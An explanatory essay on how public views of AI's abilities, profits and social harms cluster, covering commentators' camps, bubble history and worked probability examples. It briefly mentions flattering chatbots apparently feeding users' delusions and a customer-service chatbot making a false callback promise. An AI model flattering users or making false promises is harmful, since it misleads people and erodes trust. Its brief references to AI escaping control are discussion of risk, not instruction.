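# Public Attitudes to AI: Why Views on Its Abilities, Its Profits and Its Harms Tend to Go Together

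## Which claims about AI are accepted or rejected together, and who holds them?

Public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) are people's opinions about computer systems that write, program, reason and make images, and about the companies that build and sell them. Debate about AI spread beyond specialists after OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, OpenAI and rivals such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have attracted very large investments, and many politicians, artists, investors and scientists have taken public positions on what these companies are doing.

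Public arguments about AI often combine three questions, which are whether the systems work, whether the business will pay and whether society will gain. People can test the first. The second depends on accounts and forecasts, and the third on what happens to jobs, schools, elections and much else over many years. A person could easily reach a different verdict on each, but people often argue for the same verdict on all three. Some say that AI is astonishing, the companies are worth their price and the world will be better for it. Others say that AI is overrated, the companies are a bubble and the whole enterprise does damage.

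### The three claims and where each one stands

Capability claims are about what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a bold one. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reported in May that he sees a 60 percent chance that AI systems will be building their own, better successors by 2028, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made a more cautious claim in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had set AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

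The two claims can both be true, since Clark was talking about 2028 and the reviewers were judging agents of 2026. Informed people also disagree less about the present than the tone of the debate suggests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on long, messy ones. Anyone who says at the end of 2026 that the systems simply don't work disagrees with the cautious researchers as well as with Anthropic.

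Commercial claims about AI concern whether AI companies will earn enough to justify what investors put into them. Pessimists usually call AI a "bubble", meaning that prices and investment have run far ahead of the earnings that can follow. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), a July paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, argued that AI is in one. By Goswami's figures, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together put about $560 billion into AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025 and earned roughly $35 billion from AI. OpenAI had about $20 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier, and had committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion over eight years.

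The commercial question is more open than the capability question, and the answer may well differ from company to company. The four giants pay for most of their data centres out of advertising, software and cloud profits, so they would lose money if AI disappointed, but they would not go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic need outside capital to keep going, and Goswami compares them to the telecom firms that went bankrupt after borrowing to lay fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. The figures mostly describe 2025, so they may be out of date for a business that can triple its revenue in a year.

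A social-effects claim is a claim about whether AI does society more good or more harm. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (September 2026) reports a sharp disagreement between two chief executives over such a claim. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calls this nonsense.

The record so far supports neither the best hopes nor the worst fears about AI's effect on society. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, noted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to feed in some users, had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not come. Thompson pointed out in May 2026 that unemployment was still under 5 percent and that radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace,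 were growing in number and earning more. But most of the disputes are about the future, and the same person can think AI is good for medicine, bad for teenagers and possibly fatal for everyone.

### Eight possible positions

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers. Two of these are packages, in which the answers are all favourable or all unfavourable. The placement of names in the last column is rough, because hardly anyone in this debate has given a plain yes or no to all three questions.

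| Are the systems able? | Will the business pay? | Is society better off? | Who stands there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | **The favourable package.** Industry enthusiasts such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang |
| Yes | Yes | No | Many populist opponents of Big Tech; some safety advocates |
| Yes | No | Yes | Believers in a useful bubble, such as Goswami |
| Yes | No | No | Safety advocates who also expect a crash |
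| No | Yes | Yes | Few or none |
| No | Yes | No | Critics of faulty systems that companies sell anyway |
| No | No | Yes | Few or none |
| No | No | No | **The unfavourable package.** Capability sceptics who also expect a crash and see harm, such as the newsletter writer Ed Zitron |

Here, a camp means the commentators, activists and industry figures who publicly share one of the two packages. The favourable camp is easier to identify. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide that the news agency AFP wrote and the South African broadcaster eNCA published on 15 September, calls the people in this camp accelerationists. They believe that technology will advance whatever anyone does and that society benefits when it does, and they make their fortunes from its success. Besides Andreessen and Huang, the guide names David Sacks, who was the White House adviser on AI, and Garry Tan, who runs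 the startup incubator Y Combinator. Most of these people have backed the commercial claim with their own money, so they hardly need to argue for it in writing.

Some enthusiasts explicitly connect their claims about AI's abilities and its finances. Built In's *Don’t Mistake AI Hype for a Bubble* argues that talk of a bubble "suggests that the underlying technology lacks real value", and answers the financial worry by pointing to how fast the technology is advancing. A reader who accepts that definition can't believe both that the technology has real value and that there is a bubble.

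People with unfavourable views of AI are harder to characterise, partly because they focus on different objections. *The Rise of the Anti-AI Movement* (2026), the February notes of a podcast called The AI Daily Brief, sorts opponents of AI into nine kinds. The podcast is friendly to the industry and rude about some of its critics, but the sorting is useful. One kind is the capability sceptics, who think of chatbots as fancy autocomplete and whose best-known figure is Gary Marcus. Another is the people who doubt the business models and valuations, currently represented by Michael Burry, the investor famous from *The Big Short*. According to the podcast, many of this second kind expect AI to disrupt a great deal in the long run. An article about the AI crash may mention both men, but Burry's view of share prices doesn't show what he thinks of the software.

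Only one of the nine kinds of critic clearly relies on the idea that AI is weak. People who complain about "slop", the flood of low-quality machine-made images and text, might partly rely on it too. Artists who object that companies took their work, parents who worry about chatbot friendships, and neighbours of data centres who worry about their electricity bills can all accept that AI is capable. People who fear for their jobs, the largest group, more or less have to. So fewer people hold the full set of unfavourable views than the amount of criticism of AI would suggest.

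Some respected commentators also hold that AI is capable but that the investment boom is a bubble. Goswami calls the boom a "productive bubble" and expects the data centres to outlast many of the firms paying for them, as railways and fibre-optic cable did. The economist Paul Krugman made a similar historical case in *Technology Bubbles* (October 2025). He described an earlier boom whose enthusiasts were right that the technology would transform the economy, though that did not guarantee profits for the firms at its cutting edge.

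The two rows for people who think AI weak and its effects good are nearly empty, because a weak system can do little good. The row for people who think it weak, profitable and harmful is fuller. In 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described a faction they called the reformers in their essay *AI Risks*, which appears on Schneier's site, Schneier on Security. Reformers worry about policing and legal systems that disproportionately arrest and punish people of colour, and about hiring tools that mark down women's résumés. One leading reformer is Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed from its AI ethics team after she warned about the risks of ever-larger language models. A reformer can believe that an AI system does its job badly and that companies will sell many copies of it, and think it harmful for those two reasons.

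### Why safety advocates break the picture of two camps

Safety advocates think that advanced AI may escape human control or otherwise cause a catastrophe, and they want governments or companies to prevent it. They agree with AI enthusiasts that the technology is powerful, and often make stronger claims about its abilities, though the press often groups them with AI's opponents. The AI Daily Brief also observes that these critics agree with the accelerationists about how powerful AI is and worry about what follows.

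Kaste (2025) reports that Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. This fear depends on AI working very well, so nobody could share it and also believe that chatbots only seem capable.

People can reverse their view of AI's social effects without changing their view of its capabilities, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has warned about AI for some two decades. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's introduction for journalists, quotes him from around 1998, when he wanted superhuman intelligence as soon as possible and called reaching it "the Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was working on how to make such a system benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants development stopped.

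Amodei is harder to place, partly because the table relies on a yes-or-no question about whether AI is good for society. That question doesn't suit someone who expects either a triumph or a disaster and wants rules that make the triumph likelier. He warns of extinction, but he has also predicted that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, and he runs a company that, according to eNCA, is heading for a historic stock-market listing. Many safety advocates share some of this outlook. Justen remarks that the typical one remains generally in favour of technology and enjoys a ride in a driverless taxi. Justen discloses working for an organisation that receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, so the remark deserves slightly less weight, but it fits what these advocates say about themselves.

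Ranking people only by how gloomy they are about AI can group together people who disagree about what it can do. The website Doom or Bloom lists public figures on a scale from doom to bloom, starting with Yudkowsky and Soares. Third is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Fourth is Zitron, who thinks the technology can't do what its sellers promise, and fifth is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who fears that it will do far more. If the order of the list is a ranking, as it appears to be, people with opposite views of AI's abilities are next to each other. The site's second scale, for how much AI will change civilisation, is needed to tell these views apart.

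AFP's guide has the reverse gap, with no heading for sceptics such as Marcus or Burry. It sorts people by their attitude to danger and regulation into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle of large companies (OpenAI under Sam Altman, Google, Microsoft, Amazon) that talk about safety while keeping on good terms with Washington. The nearest thing to a sceptic is Yann LeCun, whom the guide lists beside the accelerationists. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and has spent years calling their warnings overblown. But a scientist might call the danger overblown because the machines will be easy to control or because they will not be very capable, and those are different views.

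Writers disagree about how many sides the AI debate has, partly because they are asking different questions. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study, sorts the debaters into two sides by their beliefs about how technology changes the world. Fortune (2023) counted "at least three extremes": people trying to ward off doomsday; Andreessen, who called for building as fast as possible; and Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the big technology companies who took a firmly negative stance. Schneier and Sanders also described three groups. Their reformers and doomsayers disagreed over whether present or future harms deserved attention, while their warriors talked about national security and China.

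Industry leaders also disagree with one another. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how three of them published rival accounts of the danger within two weeks in July 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Huang argued for open models, which anyone can download and run, because they give defenders against cyberattacks more tools. Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. All three sell AI or the hardware behind it, so their interests overlap a good deal, but they still disagree about its social effects.

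Safety advocates and accelerationists seem to disagree mostly about forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that prominent guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The disputes were mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and much less about moral values. One podcast is a narrow sample, and its guests tend to think AI matters enormously. Among such people, at least, both sides agree that AI will be powerful and disagree about its effects.

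### Populist opponents

A separate group of opponents cares more about who owns AI than about what goals it might have. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. In the United States they have mostly expressed their anger through protests and votes against data centres. A few people have turned to violence, including a petrol bomb attack on Altman's house and a shooting at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

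A populist of this sort would probably say that AI is capable, profitable and harmful. AI would not threaten many jobs if it didn't work, or enrich an elite for long if it lost money. But populists rarely say outright whether AI is profitable, and some surely expect the public to pay for a crash.

Critics of AI come from both ends of politics. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the American right between technology libertarians such as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen and nationalists such as Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Tucker Carlson. Justen describes how the nationalists found allies on the left in 2025. David Sacks and his allies wanted a moratorium that would punish states for regulating AI. Bannon, Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected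 it 99 to 1. The two groups of opponents largely disagree about what is wrong with AI. Bannon's supporters worry about jobs, children and religious values, while left-wing critics talk more about bias, copyright, water and energy.

### The "normal technology" view

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and his Princeton co-author Sayash Kapoor hold the best-known view that rejects both sets of claims. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both changed nearly everything. They contrast this view with utopian and dystopian visions of AI, which they think both tend to treat it as something like a separate species.

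Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects society in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, and companies turn it into products. People and organisations then adopt the products and slowly rearrange their work around them. Because the later stages are slow, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the big economic effects to take decades, even if laboratories move fast. They argue that both harms and benefits arise when people use a system, which gives society many opportunities to intervene. They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, to drastic measures against superintelligence. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

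Readers often mistake Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology for scepticism, perhaps because their previous book was titled *AI Snake Oil*. When GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed some users, a number of them decided that the normal-technology view had been right. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that anyone persuaded for that reason might not have understood the thesis, which concerns how AI's capabilities come to affect the world and doesn't require AI to stop improving. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference address in July, Narayanan (2026) said, "We're not AI skeptics." He compared the scale of the change to the industrial revolution and said that jobs will be radically different.

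They accept that AI is capable, with a reservation about open-ended research. Their view is compatible with either answer on the commercial claim. Thompson, summarising them, lists bubbles among the things that are normal for a new technology, along with monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of poor safety. They say the social effects depend on what institutions do, an answer the table has no place for. If they must be placed in a row, they belong in one of the two where AI is capable and society is better off.

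In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, founded a non-profit research organisation, STABL, and drew a chart to explain it. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform things, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation, habit and professional rules, that stand between capable AI and a changed society. In one corner they put the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They place many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who also think the speed of the technology is what matters. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them.

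Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine. A believer in superintelligence says it will soon cure nearly all diseases, and an opponent dismisses this because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would instead start from the slow trials and ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing and whether computer simulation could do part of the work. They argue that too few people think this way, and that this has polarised those who take the technology seriously and those who take the bottlenecks seriously.

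People who might have been allies of the position have criticised it. Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, gave a talk that same month against the phrase itself, published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). Justen had earlier left the view off his list of tribes because nobody was holding conferences, lobbying or spending millions on its behalf. The view now has a new organisation behind it, so that judgement may not last.

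### The camps are not the public

Everyone in the table writes, campaigns, invests or runs an organization. They have reasons to be consistent, or at least to appear so, because editors, donors and followers come to associate them with a particular position. Justen compares the result to sports fandom, with one side cheering when a new model disappoints and the other when it impresses.

Most people are under no pressure to accept or reject claims about AI's abilities, profits and harms together. In February the AI Daily Brief, a podcast, gave its impression, not a measurement, that the vast majority were in the middle, trying to work out what AI means for their families and towns, and that opinion had not yet hardened along party lines. YouGov found that 58 percent of Americans say they do not trust AI, but this is little help in judging their views on the three claims, because people can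 distrust AI either for working badly or for being too capable. A nurse who wants strict controls on AI in her hospital may use a chatbot at home and have no opinion about Nvidia's share price.

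## Does one claim about AI follow from another?

A commentator may give the same answer about AI's abilities, profits and harms without following a crowd, because the claims bear on one another. A company will struggle to keep selling a product that doesn't work, and a product that works very well can put people out of work. Careful reasoning would therefore produce some agreement among the answers, and it helps to know how much before blaming feeling or party loyalty for the rest.

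Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and digital rights campaigner, is a good test case. He thinks that AI is a bubble, that it can't do the jobs its sellers say it can, and that it harms workers. He has explained his reasons at length since 2023, so readers can see which of these claims he uses to support the others.

### Doctorow's arguments

In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, a column from December 2023, Doctorow argued that because AI systems "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact, a person has to check their work where mistakes matter. A radiologist with an AI assistant should study an X-ray for as long as before, then look again if the AI's reading differs from hers. That would make radiology more accurate and more expensive, but AI companies promise their customers the same work from fewer people. Doctorow thought that few customers would pay extra for quality, and that the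 uses which can tolerate mistakes, such as drawing characters for role-playing games, earn very little. He doubted that all these customers together would pay enough to keep the computers running.

Doctorow's step from what AI can do to what it can earn is reasonable, because a machine saves no money if somebody has to redo all of its work to check it. But checking is often much quicker than doing. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and AI has improved fastest at tasks that are easy to check. The argument also depends on how often AI systems made mistakes in 2023, so anyone using it now needs to recheck that premise. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was far too low to cover its spending commitments, but it was a good deal more than Doctorow had expected the "puddle" of uses to bring in.

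By 2025 he had a second argument, which hardly depends on how well AI works. Doctorow (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, compared AI companies with Amazon, which lost money for years but became cheaper to run with each generation of technology and more profitable with each customer. With AI companies, he argued, each generation of models costs more than the last and each new customer adds to the losses. He also objected to circular deals, such as one in which Microsoft gives OpenAI the use of its servers, OpenAI reports this as a $10 billion investment, and Microsoft then reports OpenAI's use of the servers as revenue. He cited a Bain & Company estimate that the industry would need to bring in $2 trillion by 2030 to make today's investments profitable.

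Doctorow's reasons for thinking that AI can't do people's jobs are different again. In an October interview, Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he said that older chess programs contained a model of the board and the rules, while language models look for statistical patterns in records of past games. A language model will sometimes put a piece on a square where it already has one, he said, because it doesn't know what a chessboard is. But how a system works is weaker evidence of its abilities than a test of what it does. Doctorow partly concedes this in the same interview, noting that doctors prescribe some drugs that they know work without understanding how.

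Doctorow (2025) also accepts that AI is good at some tasks. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, he describes using Whisper, a free transcription program from OpenAI, to find a remark he had heard on a podcast. It produced fairly reliable transcripts of 30 hours of audio, and he found the quotation and checked it against the recording. His claim about AI's abilities is therefore about whole jobs, which usually combine many tasks with responsibility for the result.

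Doctorow often states his conclusions about AI's finances and its abilities together, so a listener can easily mistake the first for proof of the second. The same systems would get the same things right and make the same mistakes if they had come out of university laboratories on modest budgets, with dull press coverage and no share prices. Doctorow (2026) himself wrote in *AI solipsists and AI cynics* that without the "stock-swindle" people would call AI's applications "plug-ins" and use them much as they have used every other technology. He and his critics may disagree about how good the plug-ins are, but he can't then use the swindle as evidence of their quality.

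Some people still hear a claim about ability when Doctorow talks about money. Daniel Miessler, who writes about technology and security, replied to one of Doctorow's lectures in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* in December 2025. Miessler praised part of the lecture but thought that people who compare AI with cryptocurrency are telling their followers not to bother learning it, as if someone had said in the 1980s that computers were a fad. That complaint is fair to anyone who thinks the crash will make AI go away, but less fair to Doctorow, who expects small models that run on ordinary computers to survive.

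Treating overpriced AI companies as evidence that AI doesn't work can also lead to bad policy. A government that expects AI to disappear in a crash may see no reason to prepare for it. But if AI works, other firms could buy the equipment cheaply after a crash and carry on, leaving the government unprepared.

### Bubbles around technology that worked

Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s is the best-documented case of a sound technology that was a terrible investment. Odlyzko (2010) reconstructs it in detail in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, though companies never built some of them. Spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, a year when the national government's entire spending was about £50 million. Odlyzko estimates that total railway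 spending, in proportion to the economy, was equivalent to perhaps $4 trillion in the United States of 2010.

Charlotte Brontë's shares in a northern railway had first sold for £50 and risen to £120, but by the end of 1849 they were worth £20. The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. In 1855 the Economist praised the railways as engineering but added that "commercially, they are great failures". Britain's working railway still grew from 2,240 miles in 1844 to more than 10,000 by 1860, and Odlyzko thinks it easy to argue that the railway mania benefited the British economy as a whole.

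The railway investors' mistake was to assume that a technology that worked well would also be profitable. Odlyzko argues that reliable figures showed too few people and goods would travel to earn the expected revenue, but that the power of the new technology, with some help from promoters, led investors to ignore them. Some economic historians disagree, arguing that dividends, growth and risk can explain the movement of share prices without any collective delusion. Either way, seeing that a locomotive could pull a train was not enough to value the shares. An AI enthusiast who answers a question about revenue by describing the latest model is making the same mistake as the railway investors.

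The dot-com crash of 2000 misled people in the opposite direction. The Nasdaq, the American stock index with the most technology companies, fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and Amazon's shares fell from $113 to under $6. Many people decided that online shopping was a fad, but online sales kept growing through the crash. According to the US Census Bureau, Americans spent $27.6 billion online in 2000 (0.9 percent of retail sales), $86.3 billion in 2005, and $1.1 trillion (15.4 percent) in 2023.

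Some heavily promoted technologies also fail. In 1989 two chemists in Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a small apparatus at room temperature. The state of Utah put $5 million into cold fusion, but other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and the field collapsed. This was more an episode of excitement than a financial bubble, but someone who took the excitement as evidence that the technology worked, or assumed that early failures always give way to success, would have been wrong.

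Past bubbles can't show whether AI is a useful technology, partly because people remember the bubbles that left railways behind better than the ones that left nothing. A better test is whether outsiders could confirm that a technology worked before the investment boom. Railways were carrying freight before the mania and the internet was carrying data before 2000, while cold fusion worked only for its discoverers, if at all. Millions of people with no stake in AI companies now use their systems to write working programs. By that test AI belongs with the railways, but the test doesn't show whether the companies' share prices are justified.

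A crash isn't final proof even that an investment will be unprofitable. Britain had an earlier railway mania in the 1830s, which *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates was comparable, as a share of the economy, to about $2 trillion of American investment in 2010. Its wildest phase ended in a collapse, but projects begun in those years later did well and investors made money. People came to think that investors had panicked too early. Odlyzko traces the much bigger mistake of the 1840s to that experience, which had taught investors that doubters were wrong.

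### How much a crash should change someone's mind

A crash is some evidence, though not proof, that AI is weak, because a weak product makes a crash more likely. To see how strong the evidence is, suppose that a person gives a 50 percent chance that AI is as able as its makers claim. If it is, she gives a 40 percent chance that the companies' valuations will prove justified. If it isn't, she gives only 5 percent, because a few companies might still profit from an overrated product. These numbers are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

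Her beliefs can be pictured as 1,000 possible worlds. AI is able in 500 of them, with the valuations holding up in 200 of those and collapsing in 300. AI falls short in the other 500, where the valuations hold up in 25 and collapse in 475. The valuations hold up in 225 of the 1,000 worlds, so before anything happens her commercial forecast is 22.5 percent.

Now suppose there is a crash, which for simplicity means that the valuations prove unjustified. AI is able in 300 of the 775 worlds where that happens, so her belief in the capability claim should fall from 50 percent to about 39 percent. That is a real change, but a small one for an event that would be in the news for months.

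If she has already watched AI pass direct tests, the crash should matter even less. If those tests have raised her belief that AI is able to 95 percent, then AI is able in 950 of the thousand worlds, and a crash happens in 570 of those. A crash also happens in about 48 of the 50 worlds where AI falls short. After a crash, she should put the chance that AI is able at 570 out of roughly 618, or 92 percent, which is three points lower than before.

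Evidence about ability can also bear on profit. If she became certain that AI was as able as claimed, she would be in one of the first 500 worlds, and her forecast of commercial success would rise from 22.5 percent to 40 percent. She would still think it more likely than not that the valuations were too high. Commercial success would be much stronger evidence about ability than a crash would, because valuations hold up in only 25 of the worlds where AI falls short. If they did hold up, her belief in the capability claim should rise from 50 to 89 percent.

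The answer depends on how likely she thinks a capable AI is to be profitable. The table varies only that probability and keeps the chance of profit at 5 percent if AI falls short.

| Chance that valuations hold up if AI is able | Belief in ability after a crash, starting at 50% | Belief in ability after a crash, starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 95% |
| 40% | 39% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 67% |

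People in the top row think the companies are in trouble whether or not the technology works. Doctorow's argument about costs puts him close to this row. If each new customer adds to the losses, a crash would come even if AI could do the jobs, so the crash he predicts wouldn't confirm his claim that it can't. The stronger his financial argument is, the less a crash would support that claim.

The bottom row describes enthusiasts who think that real ability practically guarantees profit, so a crash should badly shake their confidence in the technology. An enthusiast who insists before a crash that the technology justifies the prices, and afterwards that prices never had anything to do with the technology, has revised the link between ability and profit to suit the result. Commentators had several chances to show whether they were consistent in 2026, when events supported one claim but undermined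 another.

In practice, the cause of a crash would matter too. If investors sold their shares because interest rates rose, she would learn almost nothing about AI. If customers cancelled their contracts because the systems kept making expensive mistakes, she would learn a lot, but from the cancellations rather than the share prices.

### When both claims come from the same company

Unlike the person in the example, people very often learn about AI's abilities and its finances from the same source. The company that announces what a new model can do also reports its own revenue, forecasts its growth and predicts that its products will cure diseases. Someone who catches the company exaggerating in one of these statements should become more suspicious of the others.

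As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company is equally likely to be candid or prone to exaggeration. Nine in ten announcements by candid companies are true, compared with three in ten by exaggerating ones. Someone who doesn't know which kind of company it is should give any announcement a 60 percent chance of being true. Then the company's revenue figures turn out to be false. Exaggerating companies make seven false announcements for every one that candid companies make, so the chance that this company is candid drops from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. The chance that its announcement about a new model is true falls from 60 percent to 37.5 percent, even though that person has learned nothing about the model.

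In 2000, during the telecom bubble, WorldCom was telling audiences that internet traffic doubled every hundred days. That would be more than a twelvefold increase each year, and the real rate was closer to a doubling. WorldCom later collapsed in one of the largest accounting frauds in American history, and anyone who had relied on it for both its traffic figures and its profits was right to reject both. But people who sent email every day could tell for themselves that it worked.

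In *Why businesses lie about AI*, Doctorow (2026) gives reasons to think that the companies that buy AI are unreliable too. He relies on Nikhil Suresh, a technology consultant who has talked to hundreds of executives and employees on condition that he disguise their stories. According to Suresh, an executive who admits that the gains from AI are small implies that the other executives are liars or fools, and may lose her job to someone who will keep praising AI. Executives could escape this trap if they all told the truth at once, but they have no way to arrange it. Only ten people ever used the software that one company had built for AI agents, and the company responded by investing more in it.

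Suresh's story about a Mitsubishi chatbot shows how a company's figures can include false successes. The chatbot, which had a natural voice, politely took down all the details of a fault in his car and promised that someone would call back. Nobody called. He is certain that the company counted the conversation as a success.

The same standard applies to Suresh. He says his firm has never seen a successful AI project at a large company in a year and a half. But a consultant who sells help with failing software will see an unusual number of failures, and readers can't check stories without names. He also says most of these companies are terrible at running any software project. If so, their AI projects would often fail even with excellent AI, and the failures are better evidence of whether customers will keep paying than of what the models can do.

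In *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) thinks that AI companies employ both sincere believers in superintelligence and cynics who spread the story to sell what he calls modestly useful software. This complicates outsiders' common assumption that the companies always exaggerate what their systems can do. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whose view Doctorow discusses, argues from the bosses' long record of words and actions that many of them truly are frightened. If they are sincere, deliberate fraud is no longer a reason to doubt their claims, but they can still be wrong about their own work. A company can also have an interest in playing AI down. By Doctorow's account, when some of Nvidia's best customers began calling for limits on AI, its chief executive started to describe what his chips run as cloud software.

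Independent tests break the link between the claims, because people who have seen the results no longer need to trust the company. A good test uses tasks that the company didn't choose, and somebody other than the company marks the answers. In 2023, for instance, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited AI, the consultants who used it worked 25 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. On a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond its abilities, those who used it did worse than those who didn't. The models are much better now, so the percentages are out of date, but OpenAI's finances had no bearing on whether either result was true.

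The commercial claim has fewer tests of this kind, since most of the evidence about a private company's finances comes from the company. A stock-market listing, such as the one Anthropic is preparing, requires audited accounts. These would provide an outside check on revenue, roughly as outside benchmarks do for ability, but auditors cannot verify a forecast for 2030.

Distrust of AI companies is a good reason to doubt several claims at once, but only the parts that rest on the companies' word. Someone who learns of a misleading revenue figure and then dismisses a test by an unconnected university has gone further than the evidence supports. One explanation from psychology is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall feeling about it.

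### Harm from failure and harm from power

The claim about social effects is harder to connect to the claim about ability, because a more capable AI system would cause less of some harms and more of others. It would be less likely to lead the police to arrest the wrong person through a face-recognition error, or to miss a tumour. But it would also be more useful to a criminal trying to break into a hospital's computers, and more likely to do an accountant's work so well that nobody hires accountants.

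Learning that AI is more capable than expected should make a person less worried about some harms and more worried about others. An enthusiast who says the dangers have shrunk each time a new model comes out is ignoring the harms that more capable AI could cause. A critic who calls chatbots useless in one article and says in the next that they are about to replace everyone needs to explain how both can be true.

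As AI improves, the total number of harmful mistakes can rise for a while before it falls, because people use better systems more. If a system makes half as many harmful mistakes per use but employers use it five times as often, the total becomes two and a half times as high. The consultants in the Harvard trial did worse on the task unsuited to AI partly because they had no warning that it was unsuitable.

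Doctorow has a good explanation of how people can lose their jobs to AI that can't do them. An employee can be replaced if a salesman persuades her boss that the system is good enough. Doctorow applies the same reasoning to investors, comparing them to the judges in a beauty contest imagined by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who win by picking the contestant the other judges will pick. An investor may think that AI is worthless and still buy shares, expecting that enough bosses will believe in it to push up the price, and plan to sell before the bosses find out that it doesn't work. So in Doctorow's account, AI can eliminate jobs and make some investors rich even if it doesn't work.

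An employer can also have a sound financial reason to replace a worker with an AI system that does her job badly. Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year and does work worth $90,000 to her employer, who gains $30,000. An AI system costs $5,000 and does work worth only $50,000, so the employer gains $45,000. If the employer replaces her, the company makes $15,000 more a year, while customers get poorer service. An observer would be right to say both that the system can't do her job and that it has taken her job.

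The *Reverse centaurs* column describes a similar case. In 2025 American newspapers published a summer guide, produced by the magazine company Hearst, that recommended books a chatbot had made up. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media noticed that the freelance writer named on the reading list was practically the only author of the 64-page supplement. As an intern, Koebler had worked on similar lists with two other interns, under an experienced journalist, and fact-checkers had reviewed their work. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer was doing the work of dozens of people, could only have managed it with AI, and had no time to check the results.

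In automation theory, a "centaur" is a person who uses a machine as an assistant, as Doctorow did with his podcasts. He calls the freelancer a "reverse centaur", a person who assists a machine and whose job includes taking the blame when the machine goes wrong. The distinction explains why people can describe the same software as a delight or an ordeal, depending on whether they chose to use it.

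Companies can't keep replacing workers with worse systems forever in every industry. If customers notice the poorer quality and can go elsewhere, a rival that kept its staff will win them. Doctorow argues that monopolies and cartels control much of the economy, so their customers can't go elsewhere. That is plausible for a local electricity company or an airline with one competitor, but less so for restaurants or small accountancy firms. His argument explains particular lay-offs well, but it is much weaker as a prediction of mass unemployment, because an economy that replaced most of its workers with systems that couldn't do the work would soon have very little to sell.

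Doctorow also thinks that the bubble does harm whether or not the technology works. He blames it for data centres on land that people didn't want to give up, and for AI features that companies force into every product to show growth. He expects that when the money runs out, the companies will shut off their largest models, after the people who used to do the work have retrained or retired. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (June 2026), he called worrying about whether AI can do your job a blind alley and told critics to concentrate on the bubble. Most of his claim about social effects would therefore still hold if he turned out to have underrated the software, but it would be much weaker if the companies turned out to be profitable.

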